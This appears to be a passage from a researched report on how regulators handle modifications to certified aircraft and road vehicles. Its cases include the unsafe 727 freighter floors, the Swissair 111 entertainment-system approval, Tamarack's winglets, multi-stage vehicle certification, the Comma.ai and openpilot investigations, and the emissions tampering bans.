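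Part of the disagreement comes from what an STC requires. The applicant owns the data it submits and doesn't have to share them with the aircraft's maker. The fuel has to meet the safety rules, but it doesn't have to perform as well as 100LL. The FAA also doesn't check whether the fuel is compatible with airport pumps and storage tanks. GAMI can therefore be right that the FAA has approved its fuel for all these aeroplanes, even though the aircraft makers haven't seen enough evidence to endorse it.

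Owners bear some of the resulting risk, because they can follow every aviation rule and still lose their engine warranty. Lycoming, the largest maker of piston aircraft engines, has said that it may refuse warranty claims on engines that have run on G100UL, according to AVweb's *Lycoming Clarifies G100UL Warranty Impact*. The article also mentions a legal opinion that the FAA's approval should prevent engine makers from doing this. The FAA has declined to intervene, according to AVweb's *FAA Says Warranties Up To Manufacturers*.

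GAMI has had more than a million gallons of G100UL produced, but in summer 2026 only four airports sold it. Swift has approval for fewer aircraft but is expanding its distribution to airports in 29 states. Unlike G100UL, Swift's fuel meets a specification from ASTM International, a standards body in which fuel producers, distributors and users review each other's proposals. GAMI wrote its own specification, which the FAA accepts for an STC. The FAA says an industry standard makes it easier for manufacturers and airports to assess a fuel's risks. Other factors may also have limited G100UL's adoption.

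### An alternative to the STC

In 2018 Congress told the FAA to create another way to approve unleaded fuels. This process, now called *fleet authorisation*, has the FAA lead the testing itself, with advice from a committee that includes aircraft and engine makers and fuel distributors. The tests also cover the equipment that stores and delivers the fuel, and the fuel must have an industry specification. The FAA then publishes a list of the aircraft and engines that can use the fuel, without issuing an STC.

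This deals with much of what Textron and Piper complained about, but it has been slower to produce an approved fuel. LyondellBasell and VP Racing are seeking fleet authorisation for a third fuel, UL100, and the FAA expects to finish in 2027, about six years after GAMI received its first STC. Swift has also entered 100R in the programme, even though it already has an STC.

Neither route has yet solved the problem of mixing unleaded fuels. G100UL and 100R are approved for mixing with 100LL in an aircraft's tank, and the developers of UL100 are seeking the same approval. But none of the companies supports mixing its fuel with another unleaded fuel. A pilot could take off with one approved unleaded fuel, land at an airport that sells only a different one, and have no approved way to top up the tank. The FAA plans to test the mixtures itself.

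## Oversight after approval and three cases that tested it

The FAA approves a modification after tests on one or a few aircraft. Hundreds more may then fly with it for decades, in weather and with loads that the tests didn't cover. Some faults therefore appear only after approval, a few of them long after. Aviation law gives the STC holder duties that continue after approval, and lets the regulator order repairs or limits on every aircraft with the modification.

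### What the holder owes

Section 21.3 of the FAA rules requires the holder of a type certificate, including a supplemental one, to report certain failures and defects, such as fires caused by faulty equipment, brake failures and significant weaknesses in the main structure. The holder must report each one within 24 hours of determining that it has occurred. The holder often depends on owners and mechanics to tell it that something broke.

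According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 727 Series Airplanes* (1999), anyone who applied for an STC after 28 January 1981 must supply maintenance instructions, even if the aircraft itself only has to meet much older safety rules.

If the modification turns out to be unsafe, the FAA can require the holder to propose a design change. Once the FAA approves the change, the holder must make the details available to operators. But operators don't have to adopt it unless the FAA issues an *airworthiness directive*, a legally binding order to inspect, repair, restrict or ground aircraft that have an unsafe condition.

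### How a directive reaches each aircraft

The FAA can issue a directive only after finding that a product has an unsafe condition and that others of the same design are likely to have it too. It normally publishes a proposal and invites comments first, but it can skip this step in an emergency.

The directive lists the aircraft models it covers and, if the fault lies in a modification, the STC number. Each aircraft has a registered owner whom the FAA can notify, and maintenance records that should show which STCs mechanics have installed. The owner is responsible for complying and must record how and when they did so. The records go with the aircraft when the owner sells it, and inspectors check them periodically. It is illegal to fly an aircraft that does not comply with a directive.

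This works well as long as the records are good. When the FAA looked into converted Boeing 727s in the late 1990s, it counted 244 on the US register but couldn't tell whose STC applied to 15 of them. An FAA directive also binds only US-registered aircraft, so authorities elsewhere have to adopt it or issue their own.

A directive still applies if someone has since altered the part of the aircraft it concerns. If the alteration makes the instructions impossible to follow, the owner must propose another way to comply and explain how the alteration affects the unsafe condition. Without this rule, an owner could avoid a directive by modifying the aircraft again.

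The owner must comply with a directive even if the STC holder has gone out of business or has no repair to offer. The owner then has to find another company to design a repair, accept the directive's restrictions, or stop flying. This rule protects people on board and on the ground, but it can be hard on an owner who bought an approved modification in good faith.

### One mistake, five approvals

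STCs can be bought and sold, and a buyer may know less about the design than the original applicant. A series of Boeing 747 conversions shows how an error can spread this way.

In 1988 the FAA's Atlanta office approved two STCs for turning a passenger 747 into a freighter. The modifier, Pemco, cut a 324-square-foot hole in the fuselage for a cargo door and installed a cargo floor. The office believed the design was identical to a conversion the FAA had already approved, but Pemco's design lacked reinforcement in the fuselage skin ahead of the door. GATX-Airlog bought the STCs and converted nine more aircraft. It later got a third STC, for a newer version of the 747, using the data from the first two. Two more STCs raised the permitted cargo weight, on the assumption that all the earlier data were sound.

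Inspections that the FAA ordered in 1994 found 216 misdrilled, open or badly placed holes on a single aircraft. In 1995 the agency restricted the load on part of the floor. Then an operator asked to use a different method of complying with a separate directive on ageing 747s, and the FAA reviewed the operator's data. The FAA (1996) concluded that the converted aircraft were unsafe and that it had approved all five STCs in error.

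In 1991, the pilot of one of the aircraft had recovered from a dive that subjected it to three times the force of gravity. It was carrying 163,800 pounds of cargo, well below the permitted 214,300. The FAA estimated that the loads were only 10% below the level that would have collapsed the fuselage. Another 6,700 pounds of cargo in the front would have caused more stress than the structure could bear.

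A March 1988 structural report on the conversion documented more than 100 places where the structure was weaker than the rules required. It recommended reinforcing straps but contained no analysis of whether they would be enough. When the FAA inspected one of the aircraft, it found that some of the straps were missing.

The FAA considered ordering a repair, but nobody had calculated how loads passed through the altered structure, so nobody knew how much reinforcement it needed. Instead, the agency cut the maximum payload from 220,000 pounds to 120,000. That was too little for many cargo contracts, and the operators agreed to take all ten aircraft out of service.

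### The 727 floor

Some of the same companies had converted Boeing 727s using similar methods, so the FAA looked at those next. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 727 Series Airplanes* (1997), four companies held the STCs for these conversions, and over 300 aircraft had been converted. FAA engineers inspected some of them over four visits. On every aircraft they inspected, the cargo deck rested on the original, unreinforced passenger floor beams.

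A typical cargo container could weigh up to 8,000 pounds and took up 88 inches of the aircraft's length, a load of about 90 pounds per inch. The limit had been 34.5 pounds per inch when the same beams carried passengers, so the conversion had raised the permitted load by a factor of about 2.6.

The comparison was alarming but inconclusive, because the beams might have had strength to spare. The engineers therefore calculated what would happen in a severe downward gust. The aircraft drops suddenly, and the containers' inertia makes them pull upwards on the locks that hold them to the floor. The locks are at the front and back edges of each container, so the beams under those edges carry most of the load and the beams in between carry little.

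One operator objected that the comparison was unfair because, in such a gust, the passenger floor also had to restrain luggage pushing up from the hold below, which brought the total to 81 pounds per inch. The FAA accepted the figure but replied that passengers' weight is spread over all the beams, while a container's is concentrated on a few.

The engineers expressed the result as a *margin of safety*:

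margin of safety = (allowable stress ÷ applied stress) − 1

The allowable stress is the most stress the beam can bear. The applied stress is the stress that the worst gust or manoeuvre in the rules would put on it, multiplied by 1.5 to leave a reserve. The margin is zero if the beam is exactly strong enough and negative if it falls short.

The FAA calculated margins of about −0.55 to −0.63, which means the beams had only 37% to 45% of the required strength. Even without the 1.5 safety factor, they had only about 56% to 68% of the strength needed to survive the gust itself. A weaker, more common gust could therefore have broken a floor under fully loaded containers.

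The engineers found that the floor could safely carry about 34.5 pounds per inch, the same as the old passenger limit. That comes to roughly 3,000 pounds per container over 88 inches. The limit next to the cargo door was 2,700 pounds.

The failure of one beam could destroy the aircraft. Even a bent beam could be disastrous, because control cables and fuel lines ran through holes in the beams.

### How the FAA had missed it

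FAA engineers reviewed the original applications and found nothing to show that the floor could carry freight. FedEx's application had no stress analysis of the floor. Only one of the four STC holders had submitted the required maintenance instructions.

One commenter asked why nobody had noticed the problem earlier, since the drawings plainly showed an unreinforced floor. The FAA answered that an unmodified floor isn't necessarily a weak one, and that the applicant is responsible for complying with the rules. It added that its own staff may not look at every detail when approval is delegated, and that it would not have issued the STCs had it known about the problem. This was little comfort to small operators who had relied on the FAA's approval and now faced the bill.

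Many of the aircraft also had STCs that raised their permitted weights, and nobody had checked whether these were compatible with the freighter conversion. Installers had done the work differently on different aircraft, so a repair that suited one might not suit another. The FAA had to require changes to every manual and supplement that set a weight limit, because correcting only the freighter STC's documents would have left higher limits in the others.

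### The argument over risk

The operators pointed out that none of the converted 727s had crashed because of its floor, but the planes rarely flew with full containers. FedEx's containers averaged about 3,300 pounds, which put roughly the same stress on the floor as passengers did, so the safety record was little evidence that the floor could hold heavy loads. Inspections would not have helped much either, because the beams could break at a stress only 10% higher than the stress that first bent them permanently.

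FedEx submitted a risk assessment that estimated one dangerous event every 300 years, based on five reports of extreme gusts in about 50 million flight hours. The FAA had the stronger argument. It replied that it had chosen those five as examples from 87 reports of severe turbulence because only those five included a gust measurement. Crews had to report turbulence only if it injured someone or damaged the aircraft. FedEx had also counted only gusts above the threshold in the rules, although a floor this weak could fail in smaller gusts.

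FedEx's physical tests were no more persuasive. In one, engineers used jacks to push a container upwards with a force of about 20,000 pounds, and the aircraft's floor held. But they had built a rigid plywood frame inside the container to spread the force. The frame sent more than 80% of the load to locks on the sides of the fuselage rather than to the floor beams. FedEx later acknowledged that the locks would carry a smaller share in flight.

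In another test, a single floor beam withstood a stress of 60,000 pounds per square inch before it broke. The FAA concluded from the data that the beam had buckled at about 18,000. The test rig held the beam's ends so rigidly that it then hung like a cable instead of collapsing, while other parts of the rig supported it too little. One of FedEx's consultants said it would be inappropriate to draw conclusions from the test about a real aircraft's floor.

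### Dependence on Boeing

The companies that converted the 727s did not have Boeing's data on how loads travel through the airframe, according to Flight International. For the 727 freighter it sold itself, Boeing had found it needed to strengthen the floor substantially to carry similar loads.

The lack of data still caused trouble after the fault was known. A cargo airline association built a computer model of the fuselage to argue for higher limits, but it had to rely on Boeing's repair manual and its own measurements. The FAA rejected the model because nobody had shown that it matched the real aircraft. IAI, which was working on a repair, had only recently gained access to Boeing's drawings.

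The FAA used confidential Boeing data in its analysis, and Boeing would not let the agency release them. Operators complained that they couldn't check the FAA's case against them. FedEx eventually supplied comparable data and let the FAA publish them. These data also showed that the floor was unsafe. If FedEx had refused, operators could not have checked an important part of the FAA's evidence.

Modifiers still depend on the original maker after their work is approved. In October 2019 Boeing told customers that it might be unable to provide FAA approval for structural repairs on aircraft that other companies had modified (Kauffman, 2019, *Boeing reduces support for third-party freighter conversions*). An airline with a damaged freighter might then have to go to the conversion company or another engineering firm, which may know less about the underlying structure.

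### What the repair cost, and how long it took

The FAA first estimated that strengthening a floor would cost $100,000 per aircraft. Pemco put it at $400,000, and the FAA's final estimate was $385,000. The FAA expected the 51 Pemco conversions on the US register to cost their operators $37 million, including lost revenue. Flight International reported a higher FAA figure of $711,000 for extensive strengthening, but also that one STC holder, Kitty Hawk, had won approval for a method based on side restraints, which cost only $25,000 to $50,000. The estimates varied partly because they were for different repairs, and partly because nobody had designed a repair when the FAA made its first estimate.

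The FAA could have suspended or revoked the STCs, but that might have grounded the aircraft immediately. It chose a directive to avoid disrupting trade. The July 1997 proposal would have given operators 48 hours after the directive took effect to reduce their loads, with somewhat higher temporary limits for 120 days. The final directive, which took effect in February 1999, gave them 90 days to reduce their loads and extended the temporary limits to 28 months so that they could fit the work into scheduled maintenance. To use those limits, operators had to fly more slowly and keep the aircraft above a minimum weight, both of which reduce the effect of gusts.

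The FAA first told the STC holders of its concerns in about November 1996, and operators could still carry the old maximum loads for some two and a half years after that. No aircraft was lost in that time, but the FAA's analysis suggests that light loads and luck were part of the reason.

The FAA found the weak floors because it had seen a similar fault in another model and knew which companies had worked on both. Defect reports played no real part in the discovery, since there was nothing to report until a beam failed, and by then the aircraft might have been lost.

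### Swissair 111

On 2 September 1998, a Swissair MD-11 flying from New York to Geneva crashed into the sea off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003*, a fire had spread above the ceiling at the front of the aircraft while the pilots prepared to land at Halifax. Investigators soon took an interest in an entertainment system that Swissair had added the year before.

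The supplier, Interactive Flight Technologies, had a background in networked gambling machines. It offered to install its system for free in return for a share of the money passengers gambled, according to the TSB's *In-flight entertainment network (IFEN)*. It didn't have the expertise to fit the system into an aircraft, so it hired Hollingsead to design and carry out the installation. Hollingsead in turn hired Santa Barbara Aerospace, a private firm that the FAA had authorised to issue STCs. Santa Barbara approved the modification and became the legal holder of the certificate, although it had done none of the design or installation.

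McDonnell Douglas, which made the MD-11, supplied some data on request. But according to the TSB's *Companies and agencies involved in the in-flight entertainment network project (IFEN)*, nobody asked it to review the design, and the rules didn't require anyone to ask. The Swiss authority accepted the American certificate without a formal check of its own.

### The wrong power supply

An airliner distributes electricity through several main circuits, known as buses. The MD-11 had a cockpit switch that cut power to the cabin buses, and pilots used it when dealing with smoke of unknown origin. Hollingsead originally planned to run the entertainment system from these buses. When it found they couldn't supply enough power, it moved four of the system's power units to a bus that the switch did not control.

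A pilot who turned off the cabin buses could therefore believe the entertainment system was off when it still had power. The TSB found that Hollingsead had not considered the effect on emergency procedures. Swissair's specification had also called for a master on-off switch in the cabin, but nobody fitted one. The supplier wanted to control the system through software and faced financial penalties whenever passengers couldn't use it. A pilot had to pull a circuit breaker to shut the system down.

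Hollingsead's contract made Swissair responsible for defining the power connection, and both Hollingsead and the supplier expected it to do so. But Swissair's specification didn't mention the connection, and the TSB found no record that anyone had specifically asked Swissair to define it.

The approval documents should have exposed the problem. Santa Barbara's original proposal stated that the pilots' panels would not change, yet the final design put new circuit breakers in the cockpit. One passage described a telephone installation instead of an entertainment system, and neither Santa Barbara nor the FAA noticed. When Santa Barbara issued the first certificate in November 1996, the electrical load analysis was unfinished. This was harmless at that stage because the certificate covered only the wiring and mountings on one aircraft, with the system switched off. But later versions cited analyses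 that Hollingsead had not finished or Santa Barbara had not approved.

After the crash, the Canadian investigators asked the FAA which bus had powered the system. On 16 October 1998 four FAA specialists and some of Santa Barbara's staff spent about four hours reviewing the technical data. They reported, wrongly, that the system was on a cabin bus, and concluded that the STC complied with the rules. According to the TSB, the FAA corrected the mistake three weeks later. The specialists were answering a precise question after a major accident and still got it wrong, so a routine check of the same papers would have been even less likely to catch the error.

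The FAA then conducted a longer review, from November 1998 to the end of January 1999, of the design, Santa Barbara's practices and the FAA's own supervision of the firm. The reviewers found that the installers had not taken account of how the aircraft's electrical system was meant to work, according to FlightGlobal's *Swissair crash*. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Hazards in the Cabin* (2001) reports that the reviewers also found serious gaps in the FAA's requirements and procedures.

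The FAA banned the system from US-registered aircraft. Fifteen MD-11s around the world had it, but none was on the US register, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Bans MD-11 Inflight Entertainment System*. The ban could therefore only stop future installations. The FAA also acted on other entertainment systems. In 2001, for example, it proposed requiring a master power switch for one that a modifier had installed on Boeing 737-300s.

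### What the investigators concluded

The Canadian investigators found that the fire most likely began with an electrical arc from a wire, according to their findings as reproduced by BAAA, an archive of air accidents. A cable from the entertainment system had melted and resolidified copper on it, close to where the fire probably started. The investigators thought the arc on this cable was likely associated with the start of the fire but couldn't determine whether it came first, so they never established that the entertainment system caused the fire.

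Investigators found no link between how the system was connected to the aircraft's power and the start or spread of the fire. They put much of the blame on the certification standards for flammable materials. The covering on the MD-11's insulation blankets had met those standards but caught fire and helped the flames spread.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the crash to the use of the wrong bus. The pilots turned off the cabin buses about 13 minutes after they first noticed an odd smell, and other systems began to fail less than half a minute later. The full smoke checklist could take 20 to 30 minutes, according to the FAA's *Swissair Findings* (2022), and the aircraft hit the water within 21 minutes of the first smell.

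Swissinfo's *Electrical fire downed Swissair flight 111* went further than the findings, reporting that investigators had concluded that an electrical fault in the entertainment system was the likely cause. The findings leave open the possibility that another wire arced first.

The investigators still treated the approval itself as a safety problem. They found that the FAA's process had not ensured that Santa Barbara employed people who knew the MD-11 well enough to judge the power connection. They also thought the rules on analysing new systems were too lenient towards equipment that wasn't essential to flight. The FAA could act on the serious fault they found in the modification without proof that it had caused the crash.

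### Tamarack's winglets

Accident investigators blamed a modification by Tamarack Aerospace, an American company, but later changed their minds. Tamarack holds an STC for winglets on several models of the Cessna Citation, a small business jet. Winglets reduce drag but also add lift near the wingtips, which bends the wings more. Modifiers often reinforce the wing to compensate. Tamarack instead fitted small movable surfaces near the tips, which deflect automatically in a gust or a sharp manoeuvre to reduce the load. However, if the surface on one side moves when it shouldn't, the aircraft can roll.

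In November 2018 a Citation with these winglets crashed in Indiana, killing all three people on board. The following April, EASA issued an emergency directive after reports of incidents in which the system appeared to malfunction and pilots temporarily lost control. In May 2019 the FAA prohibited flights by the affected aircraft until their owners had an approved modification installed. Tamarack filed for bankruptcy protection soon afterwards. By July the regulators had accepted its remedy, which included strips that help the surfaces return to neutral, and the aircraft began flying again.

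In 2021 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't certify aircraft, issued its findings on the Indiana crash. It concluded that the surface on the left wing had deployed without the one on the right, for reasons it couldn't determine, and that the pilot had been unable to recover. Tamarack disputed this and asked the board to reconsider. In 2024 the NTSB reversed its finding against the winglet system.

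The reversal doesn't mean the 2019 directives were a mistake. A regulator has to act on the evidence it has, and the reports of other malfunctions were reason for concern whatever happened in Indiana. But Tamarack and its customers bore the cost of the grounding long before anyone settled the cause of the crash, and the official finding against the company stood for more than two years.

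## Road vehicles built in stages or altered after certification

In the United States, self-certification also applies to companies that finish or alter a road vehicle, even if another company designed most of it. Like the companies that converted Boeing 727s, these companies may lack the original maker's data. The law addresses this for vehicles built in stages by requiring the first manufacturer to state in advance what later companies can do without breaking the safety standards.

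### An ambulance built on a van chassis

Many ambulances start as a van with a cab and an engine but only a bare frame behind the front seats. Under 49 CFR Part 567, this is an *incomplete vehicle*, which means it already has the main systems, including the brakes, but needs more manufacturing work. A second company, the *final-stage manufacturer*, adds the body and equipment.

In the 1970s, a federal appeals court overturned an early set of NHTSA rules for vehicles built in stages, according to the agency's *Vehicles Built in Two or More Stages* (2005). The court wanted a "dual certification" for trucks sold as a chassis and cab, with each company certifying its own work. NHTSA rewrote the rules in response.

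The van maker must now supply an *incomplete vehicle document* with each chassis. As set out in the eCFR's *Vehicles Manufactured in Two or More Stages*, the document gives the maximum loaded weight of the finished vehicle, the maximum load on each axle, and the types of vehicle that a later company may build. For every safety standard that applies to those types, the van maker must also make one of these statements:

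- The finished vehicle will comply if nobody alters certain parts. The regulation gives windscreen wipers as an example.
- The finished vehicle will comply under specific conditions. In an example for air brakes, the vehicle must stay within its axle ratings, its centre of gravity at maximum weight must be no more than nine feet above the ground, and nobody may alter the brakes.
- The van maker can't tell whether the finished vehicle will comply, and makes no promise. This might apply to rear lamps that will go on a body nobody has built yet.

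The van maker certifies that the statements are accurate and that later companies can rely on them. If the document incorporates separate design guidance for body builders, the van maker must make that guidance readily available. Navistar's *Incomplete Vehicle Document* (2021), for a truck chassis, is marked "DO NOT REMOVE" on its first page because it must stay with the truck until someone certifies the finished vehicle.

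Suppose the van's document sets conditions for its brakes like those in the air-brake example. The ambulance company builds the body, weighs the vehicle, calculates its centre of gravity and finds that everything is within the limits. It can then certify, without braking tests, that the ambulance meets the brake standard. It still needs its own evidence for the parts it has added, such as the seats beside the stretcher, and for any standard on which the van maker made no promise. It then attaches a label certifying the whole ambulance. If the design of the brakes later proves defective, the van maker remains responsible for their compliance under Part 567, provided the ambulance company kept to the document.

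Now suppose a customer orders a taller body with heavy equipment stored near the roof, which raises the centre of gravity above the limit. The van maker's statement about the brakes no longer covers this ambulance. The company could move the equipment lower, start from a different chassis, or show through its own tests or engineering analysis that the brakes still meet the standard. If it takes the last option, it may sell the ambulance but becomes responsible for the brakes' compliance as well.

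This arrangement spares small body builders like the ambulance company a lot of work because, unlike STC applicants, they receive the limits with the chassis. But the van maker is responsible for anything built within those limits, so it has a reason to set them narrowly. NHTSA also doesn't check the document or the ambulance before the sale, so an error in either may go unnoticed until a vehicle fails a test or crashes.

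Sometimes a third company works on the chassis before it reaches the ambulance company, for example to lengthen the frame. If this work makes any of the van maker's statements invalid, the third company must add a signed-off correction under its own name and address, which the ambulance company can also rely on.

Months may pass before a chassis gets its body, and the safety standards may change in the meantime. The final-stage manufacturer can therefore certify to the standards in force on any date from the completion of the chassis to the completion of the vehicle. A company that builds the entire vehicle must use the standards in force when it completes the vehicle, as NHTSA told the bus maker Blue Bird in reply to a question.

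The van maker can also accept legal responsibility for the finished ambulance, in which case it doesn't have to supply the document. This might suit a van maker that works closely with one body builder and can supervise the work.

### Alterations before and after the first sale

Some companies modify finished vehicles that the manufacturer has already certified. For example, a company might replace the roofs of new passenger vans with taller ones before selling the vans to customers. Section 567.7 of the federal rules makes this company an *alterer* if its work could affect the van's compliance with a safety standard, its weight ratings or its legal type. Painting the van or changing easily attached parts, such as mirrors or wheels, doesn't make the company an alterer.

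The alterer must leave the original label in place and add its own, which gives its name and the date of the work. By adding the label, the alterer certifies that the altered van meets every safety standard the alteration affected. The original certification still covers the rest. This is similar to the division of proof under an STC, except that the alterer decides for itself which standards the alteration affected.

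These duties apply only until the first sale to someone who isn't going to resell the van. If the customer buys an ordinary van and brings it to the same company a month later for the same new roof, the company doesn't have to certify anything. The risk to passengers is the same, but the law's certification system is for new vehicles.

### The ban on disabling safety equipment

Section 30122 of Title 49 of the US Code is the main federal limit on safety modifications after a vehicle's first sale. The section, as published in govinfo's *Making safety devices and elements inoperative*, bars manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling any part that a manufacturer installed to meet a federal safety standard. A garage can't remove a required airbag just because the customer dislikes it. It can switch the airbag off during a repair if it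 reasonably believes nobody will use the vehicle in that time except for testing, under an exception included in FindLaw's *Making safety devices and elements inoperative*.

Owners aren't on the list, so someone who removes an airbag from their own car at home does not break this federal law, although state law may forbid them to drive the car afterwards. This spares NHTSA from policing millions of private garages. It also means that a company can sell a part for owners to fit themselves without those owners violating the ban.

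The ban is much better suited to removed safeguards than to added capability. A garage can fit a more powerful engine without asking whether the brakes are still adequate, as long as it doesn't knowingly disable required equipment. (Federal emissions law has its own, broader ban on tampering.)

Sometimes a person can't drive unless someone removes a safety feature. A driver who can't use pedals may need hand controls, which may not fit alongside a knee pad or airbag that the standards require. The statute lets the Secretary of Transportation exempt people from the ban if this is consistent with safety. NHTSA has used that power in Part 595 of its rules to exempt repair businesses that adapt vehicles for people with disabilities.

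The exemption covers only listed parts of certain standards. The business must register with NHTSA but doesn't need approval for each vehicle. It must also label the vehicle and give the owner a document identifying the standards the vehicle may no longer meet. The label and document matter most to a later buyer, who might otherwise assume the vehicle still had all its original protection.

### Approval in stages in Europe

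In the European Union, an ambulance built on a van chassis goes through *multi-stage type approval*. The van maker first gets approval for the incomplete vehicle, and the ambulance builder then gets approval for the completed one. Under Regulation 2018/858, each company is responsible for what it adds. An ambulance builder that changes an already approved part becomes responsible for that part too.

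The division of work resembles the American one, but a national authority must approve each stage before the vehicle can go on the road. This lets the authority catch mistakes before the sale but creates more work for the builder.

A company that builds one unusual vehicle can apply for approval of that vehicle alone. Member states may accept alternatives to the usual rules for that vehicle. The alternatives must provide an equivalent level of safety and environmental protection as far as practicable, according to the German government's explanation in the Bundesrat's *Verordnung zur Änderung straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2024), which amends Germany's road-vehicle rules.

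### How a German car loses its permit

Germany also regulates modifications to a car after it is sold. Under section 19 of its vehicle licensing regulation, the StVZO, a car's operating permit normally lasts until the owner permanently takes the car off the road. The permit ends early if a modification changes the approved type of vehicle, is likely to endanger other road users, or worsens the car's emissions or noise.

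According to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2018), the permit lapses automatically, without an official decision, and the owner may then drive the car only to have an official expert assess it. If the expert finds that the car still meets the rules, the owner gets a new permit. The rule applies whoever did the work, so unlike the American ban, it covers owners' own modifications. The drawback is that owners may not realise that they have lost their permits.

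An owner can avoid this by fitting a part already approved for that model of car. For some parts, an inspector must also promptly confirm that the part was installed correctly. The driver must then carry proof of the approval, unless the registration papers already record it.

Germany introduced the *Teilegutachten*, an expert's report on a part and the cars it suited, in 1993, and until recently many parts came with one. The German states later checked parts on the market and found so many faulty reports that they wanted to end the system. The 2024 amendments replaced the reports with a national *part type approval* from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA). The KBA can revoke an approval if the part does not comply, which makes mistakes easier to correct. The government didn't publish the error rate with its explanation of the change, so it is hard to tell how unreliable the old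 reports were.

According to the industry website Qualität ist Mehrwert, the new approvals replaced the reports in June 2025, but existing reports remain valid until 19 June 2028. Parts already fitted under a valid report are unaffected.

The amendments that the government sent to the Bundesrat, the chamber representing the states, also added a rule that anyone who changes the software of a vehicle already on the road must follow officially published procedures and the current state of the art. The standard fine for modifications that end a vehicle's permit is €800 for manufacturers and importers and €400 for other businesses, which is small for a company that sells thousands of parts.

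Under another amendment, the permit for a vehicle specially designed as an ambulance lasts only while a rescue service uses it or has it registered. If the service sells the ambulance to a private buyer, the permit ends even if nobody has altered the vehicle. Removing the medical equipment doesn't prevent this, although the authorities can grant exceptions for particular uses. Germany already had the same rule for police cars and fire engines.

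### Comma.ai's first product

The American rules are hardest to apply to products that owners install themselves to change how a car drives. In 2016 Comma.ai, a start-up founded by George Hotz, planned to sell the Comma One, a device that would steer, accelerate and brake an ordinary car under the driver's supervision.

On 27 October 2016 NHTSA sent the company a letter and a *special order*, a legally binding demand for information. Fortune (2016) reported that the agency was investigating whether the device complied with federal rules and had warned that it could prohibit sales if it found a defect. The order contained 15 questions, the first about how an owner would install the device, according to The Truth About Cars' *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (2016). Hotz had until 10 November to answer or face a fine of $21,000 a day.

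Hotz cancelled the product the next day, before anyone had established whether it was safe, and complained that NHTSA had opened with threats instead of a dialogue. But as The Truth About Cars' *Hotz Cancels Comma One Autonomous Driving Device After NHTSA Information Request* (2016) pointed out, the agency had asked only for a delay until it received the information. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* took a similar view and suggested that having to answer under oath had helped scare Hotz off.

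### Devices that fool driver monitoring

In 2018 NHTSA acted against a much simpler product, the Autopilot Buddy. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car but warns drivers who don't keep their hands on the wheel. The Autopilot Buddy was a magnetic attachment that made the car register hands on the wheel when there were none. Its seller called it a "nag reduction device". NHTSA said the device's main function was to disable a safety feature, and sent the company a cease and desist letter. Fleishman (2018) reported in *Device That Fools Tesla’s Autopilot Is in Government’s Crosshairs* that the company had to stop selling and marketing the device in the United States and certify by 29 June that it had done so.

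The ban on disabling safety equipment would have been of limited use here, because it did not apply to the drivers who attached the device, and no federal safety standard required Tesla to monitor drivers' hands. But NHTSA also regulates aftermarket equipment, so it could act against the one company selling the device instead of its many customers.

Newer devices plug into a car's internal network and feed its software false information. In April 2026 Carscoops described modules, costing about €500, that made a Tesla behave as if it were in a country where the company could offer Full Self-Driving, its more advanced driver-assistance system. According to Electrek, Tesla found affected cars in Europe, China, South Korea and Turkey and switched the system off remotely, leaving them with basic Autopilot. Tesla could do this because it still had a connection to each car, a means of enforcement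 that makers of older vehicles lacked.

Driver monitoring has since become one of the reasons for approving such systems. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving in the Netherlands after more than 18 months of assessment and testing. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the system is at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. An owner who defeated the monitoring would undermine RDW's main reason for considering the system safe, even though the car would steer and brake as before.

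### The 2026 investigation of openpilot

Comma.ai returned to the market with openpilot, driving software whose code anyone can copy and change. It runs on a $999 device that the owner attaches to the windscreen and connects to the car's controls. In some cars it handles both steering and speed, and in others it only keeps the car in its lane (汽车商业评论, *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查*, 2026).

On 21 September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 30,000 comma.ai devices and the openpilot software itself. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that cars with the device had hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane in five crashes, killing three people and injuring 11. NHTSA learned of the crashes from mandatory crash reports, a consumer complaint and contact with the police. Its early review suggested that openpilot may not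 have detected the vehicles ahead or responded to them adequately.

The agency also pointed to Comma's marketing, which promised "hands free driving" and hours without intervention. Comma's instructions require the driver to stay alert and ready to take over.

It may be hard to establish who is responsible. In one of the two fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit a parked police car that had its warning lights on, killing two passengers in the Toyota. The Toyota's Comma device was running FrogPilot, a version of Comma's openpilot software that other developers had modified, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). The investigators will need to find out whether the fault was already in openpilot or came from the modification.

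Investigators will also have to check what the software was doing during each crash. NHTSA has confirmed that Comma's system was on or engaged in several of the crashes, but the device can be on without controlling the car. Five crashes are too few to show whether openpilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Comma counts more than 414 million miles driven, but NHTSA may not know of every crash, and a fair comparison would need crash rates for similar cars on similar roads. The investigation is preliminary. Comma released another version of openpilot in October 2026.

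## Vehicle emissions rules on tampering and aftermarket parts

Section 203(a)(3) of the Clean Air Act bans tampering with a vehicle's emission controls and making or selling parts that defeat them. Both bans apply to everyone, unlike the federal ban on disabling safety equipment, so American federal law lets car owners remove their own airbags but not their own catalytic converters. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces both emissions bans.

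### The two bans

*Tampering* means removing or disabling anything that a manufacturer installed to meet the emissions rules. Before a vehicle reaches its first owner, this is illegal even if the person didn't realise what they were doing. After that, it is illegal only if the person did it knowingly.

The other ban covers anyone who makes, sells, offers or installs a part if "a principal effect" of the part is to bypass or disable an emission control. The person must know, or have reason to know, that the part is for this purpose. A part that also has other effects, such as extra power, can still be an illegal defeat device.

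EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) lists the maximum civil penalties at the time: $48,192 per act of tampering for a manufacturer or dealer, $4,819 per act for an individual, and $4,819 per defeat device. A company that sold 10,000 defeat devices therefore faced a theoretical maximum of about $48 million. These amounts rise with inflation.

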